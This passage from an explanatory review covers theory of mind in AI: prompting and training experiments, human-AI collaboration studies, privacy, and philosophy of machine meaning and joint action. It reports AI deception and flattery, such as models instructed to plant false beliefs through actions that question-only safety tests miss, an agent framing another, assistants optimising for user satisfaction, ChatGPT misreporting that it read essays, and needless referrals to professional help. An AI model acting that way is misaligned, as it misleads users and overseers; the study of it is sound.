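- Reinforcement learning: the model earns rewards for answering such stories correctly. Only Llama received this training.

The models then worked with simulated users on nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal: answering questions in five subjects from the ChatBench test, writing code, and editing documents. The other two were sets of conversations about mental health and emotional support, scored on seven qualities such as listening, empathy, and safety. Finally, real people ranked the models' replies. In the table, an asterisk marks a significant improvement over the unmodified model and a dagger marks a significant decline.

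| Model and technique | ChatBench | Mental health | Emotional support | Average rank from people (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.18 | 7.37 | 7.36 | 2.53 |
| with foresee and reflect | 83.43 | 7.58* | 7.54* | 2.48 |
| with perspective-taking | 82.63 | 7.58* | 7.42* | 2.43 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 83.31 | 7.40 | 7.47* | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.38 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 3.09 |
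| with foresee and reflect | 70.98 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 2.97 |
| with perspective-taking | 69.85 | 7.49* | 7.53* | 2.88 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 69.62 | 7.36 | 7.39† | 2.98 |
| with reinforcement learning | 70.81 | 7.38 | 7.39† | 3.08 |

No technique significantly improved any of the seven goal-oriented tasks. Only one of 35 comparisons in individual ChatBench subjects was significant, a 6.55-point drop in physics for the fine-tuned Llama, and one significant result in 35 could easily occur by chance. GPT-4o's gains of 2.6 to 4.3 points in moral reasoning, where theory of mind seems most relevant, were not significant. The coding and editing tests had only 100 items each, too few to detect a modest effect.

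The gains in supportive conversation were small, at most 0.21 points. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's score for ethical conduct by between 0.16 and 0.40 points.

Part of the explanation may be that the techniques hardly improved theory of mind. On one story test, GPT-4o went from 49% to at most 52%, and on another, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. Such small changes were unlikely to have much effect. The exception, Llama with reinforcement learning, is the study's clearest case of a higher score that didn't carry over. It rose from 61% to 81% on the second test but was no better at the goal-oriented tasks and had the largest falls in ethical conduct.

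### What the participants noticed

For the rankings, 100 people each chose a problem close to their own experience, such as a breakup or poor sleep, and had a three-round conversation about it. Half saw replies from the versions of GPT-4o and half from the versions of Llama. In each round they ranked the anonymous replies, and the conversation continued from the one they liked best.

Participants ranked both prompting techniques slightly above the unmodified models, but they barely agreed with one another. Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement among rankings and 1 when they are identical, was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = 0.94). With 50 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a W of 0.10, so a strong shared preference is unlikely. A slight one could have gone undetected.

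A low W could mean that people saw no difference between the replies, or that they disagreed about which was better. Their comments suggest some disagreement. Some participants wanted sympathy before advice, while others found that long-winded and wanted a short list of things to do. The unmodified GPT-4o even ranked first for breakups. Because each round continued from the favourite reply, few participants can have had a whole conversation with a single version, so any benefit from an understanding that builds up over several turns would have been hard to see.

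The complaints are more informative than the rankings. Participants said that models "just jump into solutions" when they should ask questions first, and repeat advice people have already tried. Several thought it was excessive to recommend professional help to someone who had only mentioned feeling down. These are failures to work out what a person knows or wants. A better theory of mind might well fix them, but these four techniques did not provide it.

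Both models date from 2024, and neither was built to reason at length before answering. Newer models may gain less from the two prompts because they already do much of this without being told, or they may gain more because they use the instructions better. The study is good evidence about how four techniques work on two old models, but much weaker evidence about whether theory of mind matters to a partner.

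### Training on conversations

Other researchers skip the story tests and train models on conversations. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the observation that developers usually reward a model for its next reply, which favours answering at once over finding out what the user needs. They instead value a reply by where the conversation is likely to go:

MR(m) = E[R(h + m + f)]

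Here h is the conversation so far, m is the reply, and f is a possible continuation with a simulated user. R scores the whole conversation for success and engagement, minus a penalty for length, and E averages over continuations. A question that delays the answer by one turn can receive a high reward if it leads to a better result later.

With simulated users, the trained Llama model solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model when it was instead prompted to ask questions. In the more valuable test, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. With the trained model, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. Training for a whole conversation can therefore benefit real users, but the model may not have understood them better, since a habit of asking useful questions might explain the gains.

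Zeng and colleagues train an assistant's understanding of the user more directly. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, can ask a question or write a draft. After each draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft before showing it. During training, the simulated user also replies to the drafts that the assistant would normally not show, so the assistant can compare every prediction with a reply.

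On mathematics, the assistant scored 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for one trained with the same reward but without drafts or predictions. A version that drafted and revised but wasn't trained to predict replies scored 77.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from drafting and revising. The prediction training added 1.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in coding. Both gains were within the margin of error, but the training raised the score in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues made. It also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Making the assistant ask more questions lowered its scores.

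One model simulated all the users in this study, in both training and testing. The assistant may have learned that model's habits, much as the clue-givers in the Wavelength game wrote clues that worked better for a copy of themselves than for people.

### Whose theory of mind matters?

An assistant can satisfy its user and still make the pair less accurate than one of them would be alone. To measure this, researchers compare the pair's results with a baseline and divide by the spread of scores:

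g = (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

Whether working with an AI improves a person's results depends on the baseline. Suppose a person answers 60% of questions correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 72%. The pair scores 12 points higher than the person alone but 8 points lower than the AI, the better of the two, so the person would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

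*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI pairs did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the stronger partner alone, pairs did better when that partner was the person and worse when it was the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update for generative AI, covers 420 papers and reports corresponding figures of 0.53 and −0.35. But only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes include the AI working alone, and results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks.

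Pairs did better when they divided the work. This makes sense if the hard part is knowing when to rely on a partner, because a fixed division removes many of those decisions. But the association may have other causes, and neither analysis measured theory of mind.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) measured theory of mind in the people working with the AI. They had 667 participants solve reasoning problems with and without an AI. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23, so a far weaker model provided much of the benefit. People who were better at taking another's perspective did better with the AI but no better alone. Northeastern University describes some participants who opened with "Help me answer this question" and left out the question, and others who told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation fit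 for a 12-year-old. Riedl and Weidmann also found that when the same person's perspective-taking rose or fell, the quality of the AI's answers did too.

A smaller pilot study had a similar result. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people's forecasts with prices in a real-money prediction market. Most people either deferred to the AI or used it to confirm what they already thought. A minority reasoned with it and matched or beat the market. They showed more perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity than the others.

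*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) comes close to concluding that the human partner's theory of mind is the one that counts. It argues that collaboration needs two sides that can adapt to each other, that an AI can do this without a theory of mind, and that pretending it has one may do harm. It cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which helping people understand the agent was what mattered.

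But there is evidence on the other side. *DPMT* (2025) describes an agent for a cooking game that infers its partner's intentions. It scored higher with human players and got in their way less often, though the players followed fixed strategies, which made them easier to predict. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), people who worked with a personalized AI produced more creative campaigns than either the AI alone or people with a generic tool. The average pair in the meta-analyses didn't outperform the AI alone. Information about the user can evidently help, but an AI that receives it in advance has less to infer, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of inference.

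### Advisers that know their team

In *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave AI advisers information about whole teams. In a simulated building collapse, 113 teams of three searched for victims. Only the medic could diagnose injuries, only the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter moved fastest, so the players had to share what they knew. Eighty-four teams had one of six AI advisers, 14 had a human adviser and 15 had none.

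The AI advisers could see what each player saw, and from this they estimated what each player believed and intended. They also received a profile of every player. Half of each profile covered skill at the task, such as sense of direction and video game experience. The other half covered teamwork and included a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Teams with low profiles on both halves did better with an AI adviser than with none, and gained about as much as they did from a human adviser. Teams with high profiles didn't benefit, and the AI may have held them back. A good adviser would presumably notice when a team is doing well and stay quiet.

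The experiment can't show how much the profiles contributed, because every AI adviser had them. The comparison also relies on the roughly 50 teams at the two extremes, few of which lacked an AI adviser. The experiment does show that an adviser can help one team and be a nuisance to another, a difference that an average effect can hide.

### What people count as social intelligence

People who use an AI judge its social abilities without any test. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, 200 American adults described in their own words what makes an agent seem socially intelligent. They most often mentioned:

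| Ability | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Handling the flow of a conversation | 36% |
| Communicating in a natural, human way | 31.5% |
| Grasping the user's intent or situation | 30% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27% |
| Offering help unprompted | 25% |

Grasping the user's intent is the closest of these to theory of mind, but 70% of participants didn't mention it. When they rated current agents, their overall judgement of social intelligence correlated most strongly with whether agents respond well to emotions (0.64) and least with whether agents act on intentions of their own (0.37). An agent can therefore seem to understand people because it converses fluently and sympathetically, so satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of how well it understands them.

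People also approve of these agents more than they want one themselves. Participants rated 12 uses, such as a robot that suggests a break when someone is overworked. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated how glad they were that a service existed for others an average of 0.20 points higher than how willing they were to seek it out themselves. The most wanted service was a chatbot that reports an elderly parent's fall.

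### Helping and misleading

A robot can make itself understood by choosing the action a that maximises P(b | a), the probability that its owner comes to believe b. The calculation doesn't require b to be true, so the robot can use it to direct its owner to the wrong cupboard as well as the right one.

The experiment by Slater and colleagues, in which models created beliefs by moving people and objects, shows both uses. An assistant might point its user to current flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late. An agent that has misbehaved might leave evidence that incriminates another agent.

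Most models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. The result is only limited reassurance, because creating a false belief means controlling what someone doesn't see, which is harder for people too. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested.

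Safety tests that only ask questions could also miss the ability. GPT-5 succeeded by acting in 74 of the 440 tasks with false beliefs where it had answered the matching questions wrongly. But Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to create, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would deceive anyone unasked.

An assistant can manipulate a user without lying. The assistant built by Zeng and colleagues revises its drafts until it expects the user to be satisfied. Their experiments also scored it on correct work, which limited how far it could go to please the user. Without such a score, flattery may be the easiest way to get a satisfied reply.

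### The price in privacy

A robot can hardly know that its owner has a false belief about the cupboards unless it knows what the owner has seen. The advisers in the rescue experiment had this information because they could see what each player saw and had read the players' questionnaires. To get equivalent information, a home robot would need a camera that is always on.

Few people want that. In the survey about which data a home robot could use and store, up to 76.5% of participants would let it record speech while they were talking to it, if the data stayed on the device. Only 4.5% to 23%, depending on the conditions, would allow continuous recording. The least popular option was continuous video, stored in the cloud, from a robot that a person operates remotely.

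Storing data locally protects recordings from outsiders, but the robot may still infer things its owner never chose to reveal, such as a loss of interest in a spouse or the first signs of forgetfulness. Privacy and the loss of human connection were among the participants' most common worries, at 16.5% each. Another 14% mentioned relying too much on the agent and 10% mentioned manipulation, while 36.5% had no concerns.

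### Should developers build it?

Developers have a good reason to give AI a better theory of mind, because users already get advice they have tried before and have to correct assumptions that a partner would not have made. The teams that gained most from an AI adviser were also the least equipped to manage without it.

The objection is that the benefits to real people are still mostly small or unproven, while anyone who wants to manipulate people can use the same ability right away. Some of the benefit may be available more safely, because dividing the work clearly and teaching people what the machine knows both seem to help, and neither involves inferring anything about the user's mind.

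The objection is much stronger for some inferences than for others. To mention that the coffee has moved, a robot only needs to infer which cupboard its owner thinks it is in, and it can discard that inference once the owner has the coffee. A permanent record of the owner's moods and weaknesses would add little to that kind of help but would make the owner much easier to exploit. Developers can't easily build a theory of mind that works only for honest purposes, but they can limit what the robot observes and how long it remembers, and let the owner see and correct what it has inferred.

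## Must a social partner have intentions of its own?

So far the robot has had to work out what its owner intends. But on Grice's account of speaker meaning, the robot also needs intentions of its own to mean anything by "I'll finish the floor once you're up". Many philosophers doubt that a machine can have intentions. If they and Grice are right, the robot has never told its owner anything, even if its remarks have been useful.

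### The argument from speaker intentions

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. To mean something by an utterance is to intend a hearer to respond in a certain way, partly by recognising that intention.
2. A machine that runs on a language model has no such intentions.
3. So the machine means nothing by what it produces.
4. If people find meaning there, they have supplied it themselves.

Someone could accept all four steps and still say that the robot's words have their ordinary English meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue against this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window," though everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would still call her statement false, and they conclude that what she said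 depends on the kind of bat she had in mind. On this view, if the robot says "I've put the glasses away" with nothing in mind, there is no fact about whether "glasses" means wine glasses or reading glasses.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply to an utterance. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking. She has this intention if a thought about the car leads her to say "boot", even if she doesn't think about conventions.

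For the second step, they look at how language models work. A model converts text into numbered pieces and learns which pieces tend to follow which. It could process amino acids in the same way, so they argue that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next piece. One of their supporting points is weak, because a model represents "bat" identically for every meaning, as they say it does, only when the word first enters the model. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that the model then uses the surrounding words to compute a new representation of each occurrence, so "racket" near "tennis" is represented differently from a "racket" that keeps someone awake.

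There is also evidence against the related claim that models can't interpret other people's communicative intentions. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that a simple classifier could detect from the internal activity of six models whether a person sharing something wanted it recognised or evaluated. Three of the six didn't act on this information by default, and might critique the code of a project that a user had shared with pride. But representing what a user intends is different from having intentions of one's own, so this result doesn't refute the second step.

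The fourth step is to explain why meaningless text is so useful. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, readers in effect pretend that a competent speaker produced it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because only that interpretation answers the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". They think a photocopied book is different because the copier preserves what the author meant, while a model composes text that nobody meant.

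### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that supports the same conclusion. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

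The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to give. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them a meaning.

They illustrated the bear problem with answers from GPT-2, and *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) objects that their conclusion doesn't carry over so easily to later models. Current chatbots, which have learned from far more text than two castaways could write, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus thought experiment has turned out to be a poor prediction of what a system trained on text can do.

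As an argument about meaning, the octopus thought experiment never depended on the bear. Bender and Koller think that the octopus meant nothing even while its replies were good, so better replies wouldn't change that. But then its failure with the bear isn't evidence for their view either. The argument rests on the intuition that a creature that has never encountered a coconut can't talk about coconuts.

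### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this intuition is wrong even about people. Suppose Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody because it would have no such history.

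On this view, the octopus is more like Luke than like the ants, because it learned "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts. Language models also learn from words that people have used to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been a screen on which he exchanges messages. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would probably accept that his words refer to things he has never seen.

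Sceptics reply that a word's history isn't enough. Saul Kripke, one of the philosophers behind this view of reference, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Hilary Putnam, the other main source of the view, set a similar condition. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need a minimal, unspoken intention to follow their community's usage, and leave open whether models have it. Their argument removes lack of contact with the world as a reason for doubt, but doesn't settle the dispute about intentions.

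Stone and Stojnić go further and deny that words need a speaker's intention to have meaning. In one of their examples, a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests the patient, it would be bizarre to say the message had no meaning. In another, a speaker intends to say "tennis racket" but says "tennis bat", and so uses the word "bat" without intending to. Stone and Stojnić think an utterance has meaning if its words have the right conventional form and history and fit into the conversation in the right way. A chatbot's output can meet these conditions whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

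They add that critics of chatbots need this conclusion too, because they can call a chatbot's statement false only if it means something. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it had not retrieved them.

The text message is the weaker example, since the doctor did intend those words for somebody. The slip of the tongue is harder to explain away, and together with the point about falsehood it makes a good case that a machine's sentences have meaning. But Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave aside whether the machine itself means anything by them. A robot's owner may not care about that when it says "The coffee is in the right-hand cupboard", because a true sentence is enough to find the coffee. It matters more whether anyone has undertaken to do the work when the robot says "I'll finish the floor at four".

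### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a reply to the second step. One could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, having beliefs, desires and intentions just means being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail. So if we can reliably predict what the robot does by assuming that it intends to let its owner sleep, then it does intend this.

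The same test can apply to the more complicated intentions in Grice's definition. A robot that intends its owner to recognise that it is telling them something should get the owner's attention first, repeat itself if the owner seems not to have heard, and stop once the owner nods. A robot that gives its message to an empty room would fail. The test doesn't require anyone to find the intention inside the robot. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that on this view an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but would not be necessary.

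The same paper explains why the intentional stance can be harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Saying that a robot wants quiet is not much use if one sentence in a prompt can make it seem to want noise. The stance would be easier to apply to a household robot with stable goals than to a chatbot that can play any character.

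*AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as an instinct that misleads people into seeing beliefs and feelings in language models, which it says have none. People can take the stance too readily. But Dennett judges such attributions by how well they predict behaviour, so a critic has to show that they predict it badly or that prediction is the wrong test.

Ned Block criticised the test itself in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one each time. It would converse as sensibly as a person, yet few people would say that it intended anything. Such a machine could never be built because the list would be too long, and language models don't work this way. But anyone who shares Block's judgement about the machine must think that the process behind the behaviour matters too, so how language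 models work becomes relevant again.

### Pragmatics for speakers that are not human

Gvoždiak suggests that the theory may need revising. He argues that pragmatics in Grice's tradition assumes specifically human rationality and is concerned with truth, whereas language models work by predicting probable words. He prefers probabilistic theories such as the rational speech act model, which treat communication as a matter of degree and of choosing well under uncertainty. He also wants researchers to study how people change the way they talk when one of the speakers is a machine. In one study he cites, words typical of ChatGPT became more common in YouTube videos.

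The proposal is sensible as a research programme, but it doesn't refute the sceptic. The speaker in the rational speech act model chooses words for their effect on a listener, and a researcher has to specify that goal. A language model's output may fit the equations even if the language model has no such goal. If "communicate" is redefined to require no intentions, a sceptic can agree that machines communicate in the new sense and still argue that they don't in the old one.

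Gvoždiak is also more pessimistic than his proposal suggests. He thinks that two people who begin with different assumptions tend to converge, but that a person and a language model can't, even in principle, because what each can take for granted is too different. That seems too strong, since pairs of a person and a model became more accurate in the tangram experiment with feedback. People and models can evidently build some shared understanding, though less well than two people do.

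### Could a robot help to carry a table?

Suppose the owner and the robot carry a table together, each holding one end. Psychologists and roboticists usually count this as joint action, because the two coordinate their actions to bring about a change. Many philosophers require more than coordination, since two strangers on a pavement can coordinate their steps without walking together.

Michael Bratman explains joint action in terms of individuals' intentions. Each partner intends that the two of them move the table, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Their detailed plans also have to fit together, which they don't if the owner is heading for the hall door and the robot for the garden. All of this has to be common knowledge between them.

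A robot could meet much of what Bratman requires, because he defines intentions largely by their role in planning. Once someone moving a table has decided to use the hall door, they stop considering the garden route and start working out how to tilt the table. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions even in this sense, because training teaches them to produce whatever output scores best, which need not commit them to any outcome. But a robot can have a separate planner that keeps to a route, allows for the owner's movements and waits if the owner stumbles. It is harder to make the partners' intentions and plans common knowledge between them, for the same reasons that common ground is hard to establish. Some critics think Bratman asks too much even of people, since small children do things together before they can reason about intentions that concern other intentions.

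Margaret Gilbert argues that interlocking intentions don't account for the obligations between partners. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment. The partners create it by openly showing that they are ready to act together, and neither can cancel it alone. The robot can say that it is ready, keep hold of the table and ask before letting go, so it can behave as if it were bound by such a commitment.

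But a joint commitment binds both partners to each other. If the owner drops their end to answer the phone, few people would think the owner owes the robot an apology. If the owner doesn't owe one, there was no joint commitment, however well the robot behaved. If the robot drops its end, the owner may well complain, but probably to the manufacturer rather than to the robot.

Michael Tomasello's account centres on shared intentionality, the ability and motivation to share goals and attention with others, which he thinks sets humans apart from other apes. In experiments he published with Felix Warneken and Frances Chen in 2006, an adult stopped partway through a joint task or game. Children aged 18 and 24 months often tried to get the adult to continue, but chimpanzees never did. Some children even put the reward back into the apparatus to start the game again.

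A robot could learn the skills involved. If the owner stopped in the doorway, it could ask what was wrong, and it could swap ends of the table because it knows both roles. It is more doubtful that a robot could have the motivation. The children seemed to enjoy doing things together, while the robot moves the table because somebody told it to. A designer could make the robot seek out joint activities, but Dennett and Block would then disagree about whether it wanted them.

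### Weaker kinds of joint action

*Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* (Schleidgen and Friedrich, 2022) concludes that people can't yet legitimately speak of joint interaction with robots, because it requires each side to understand the other. Others have proposed weaker notions. Johanna Seibt describes asymmetric forms of sociality, in which one partner lacks the capacities needed to be held to norms. In her view, a robot can simulate interaction in various ways, and the result is social to varying degrees.

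Schleidgen and Friedrich object that this would either lower moral standards to suit robots or create a double standard. Their worry is reasonable for words such as "promise" and "responsible", but less convincing for carrying a table, since people already do things together with partners they can't hold to norms. A parent and a two-year-old can carry a cushion together, although nobody would blame the child for letting go. The weaker notion does harm only if someone infers from "we carried it together" that the robot is partly to blame for any damage.

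A modest notion of intention also has practical uses. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, want machines to explain both their immediate and their longer-term intentions, so that people working with them feel more in control. In a flight-simulator study they cite, the more the automation did, the less responsible participants felt for avoiding a conflict. The robot could say that it is turning left to get the table legs through the door. The owner can use that information without deciding whether Gilbert would call the robot a partner.

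### Virtual bargaining

People moving a table together have to agree on many small things, such as who will walk backwards and what a nod at the door means. They don't have time to discuss them all, and any discussion would depend on words and gestures whose meaning they had already agreed on. Communication therefore seems to require agreements about signals that people could only reach by communicating.

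Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that people avoid this circularity through virtual bargaining, in which each partner acts on what the two would agree to if they could negotiate. Neither has to guess what the other expects them to expect, because both are working out the same agreement.

Chater illustrates this with a game that Jennifer Misyak and colleagues used in experiments. Three boxes each contain a banana or a scorpion. Opening a banana box wins both players points, and opening a scorpion box loses them many. The sender can see what is inside but can communicate only by placing one token on one box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. The players are anonymous and change partners every round, so they can't build a code.

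| What both players know | Where senders usually put the token | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| One banana, two scorpions | On the banana | Opens the marked box |
| Two bananas, one scorpion | On the scorpion | Opens the two unmarked boxes |
| Two bananas, one scorpion, and the receiver can open only one box | On a banana | Opens the marked box |

In the second row, the token means the opposite of what it meant in the first, and most players see this at once. The virtual bargain explains why. If the token marked a banana, the receiver could safely open only that box, since each of the other two would have an even chance of holding the scorpion. The players can get both bananas if the token marks the scorpion, so they would have agreed to use it that way.

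The simpler explanation that senders always mark the odd one out fits the first two rows but not the third, where they mark a banana even though the scorpion is still the odd one out. Senders also mark the scorpion much less often when they know that the receiver hasn't been told there are two bananas. The rational speech act model would be hard to apply here, because it starts from a literal listener who knows which signals are true of which situations, and a bare token isn't true of anything.

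So partners can create a signal without first discussing it, but they still need a good deal in common. They learn from the rules of the game what they both know. They also have to imagine the same bargain, although six different codes would identify a single banana equally well. For instance, they could mark the box to the right of the banana, or the first box if the banana is in the last. People choose the simplest code and can rely on others to do the same. Chater points out that an AI can't assume its mind works like a person's. Evidence from earlier sections supports this concern, since most models in the word game chose as if their partner shared their knowledge, and models described tangrams differently from people.

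According to Chater, large language models "are not, indeed, attempting to communicate at all." His evidence includes GPT-3's answer that a blade of grass has one eye, which is weak evidence about models in 2026. He also says that these models bypass the social inferences behind human language. Kwon's finding that models represent what a user is trying to do is evidence against a strong version of that claim.

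Virtual bargaining also suggests a less demanding answer to the question of intentions. On Chater's account, a signal means what the partners would agree it meant if they were cooperating, so even enemies who expect to be lied to can understand each other. To take part, a robot would need goals, to give it something to bargain for, and a good sense of what people find obvious. It would not need to be able to have obligations to its owner. Chater cites a computer implementation for the banana game, but he thinks that implementing virtual bargaining for everyday life might require modelling human thought as a whole.

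### Why people's reactions don't settle the question

People often treat machines as social partners. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging its users' words into questions, and some users felt that they were talking to someone sympathetic. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues summed up a series of experiments in the phrase "computers are social actors". In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper, as though they were being polite to it, but they later denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

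Later attempts to reproduce this result have been less successful. In 2002, Mikael Goldstein and colleagues found that people were not polite to small handheld computers. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated the computers as if they were human. She suggests the effect may occur only with new kinds of technology. If so, it may be strong for today's talking robots and fade as people get used to them.

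None of this is good evidence about whether the machines have intentions. Almost everyone would agree that ELIZA had none, yet people responded to it socially. If people would react in much the same way to a machine with intentions and one without, their reaction can't show whether a machine has them. The failed replication supports the same conclusion, since people's familiarity with desktop computers changed between the 1990s and 2023, but whether the computers had intentions did not.

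Raul Hakli argues that if people conceive of their interaction with robots as social, this is at least initial evidence that it is social. His argument has some merit, because some social facts do depend on how people treat things. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. But a friendship or a joint commitment also requires both parties to be willing. Schleidgen and Friedrich also reject Hakli's argument on moral grounds. Calling a robot a social agent may imply that people have duties towards it or that it is responsible for what it does, and they think such claims need a better foundation than people's impressions.
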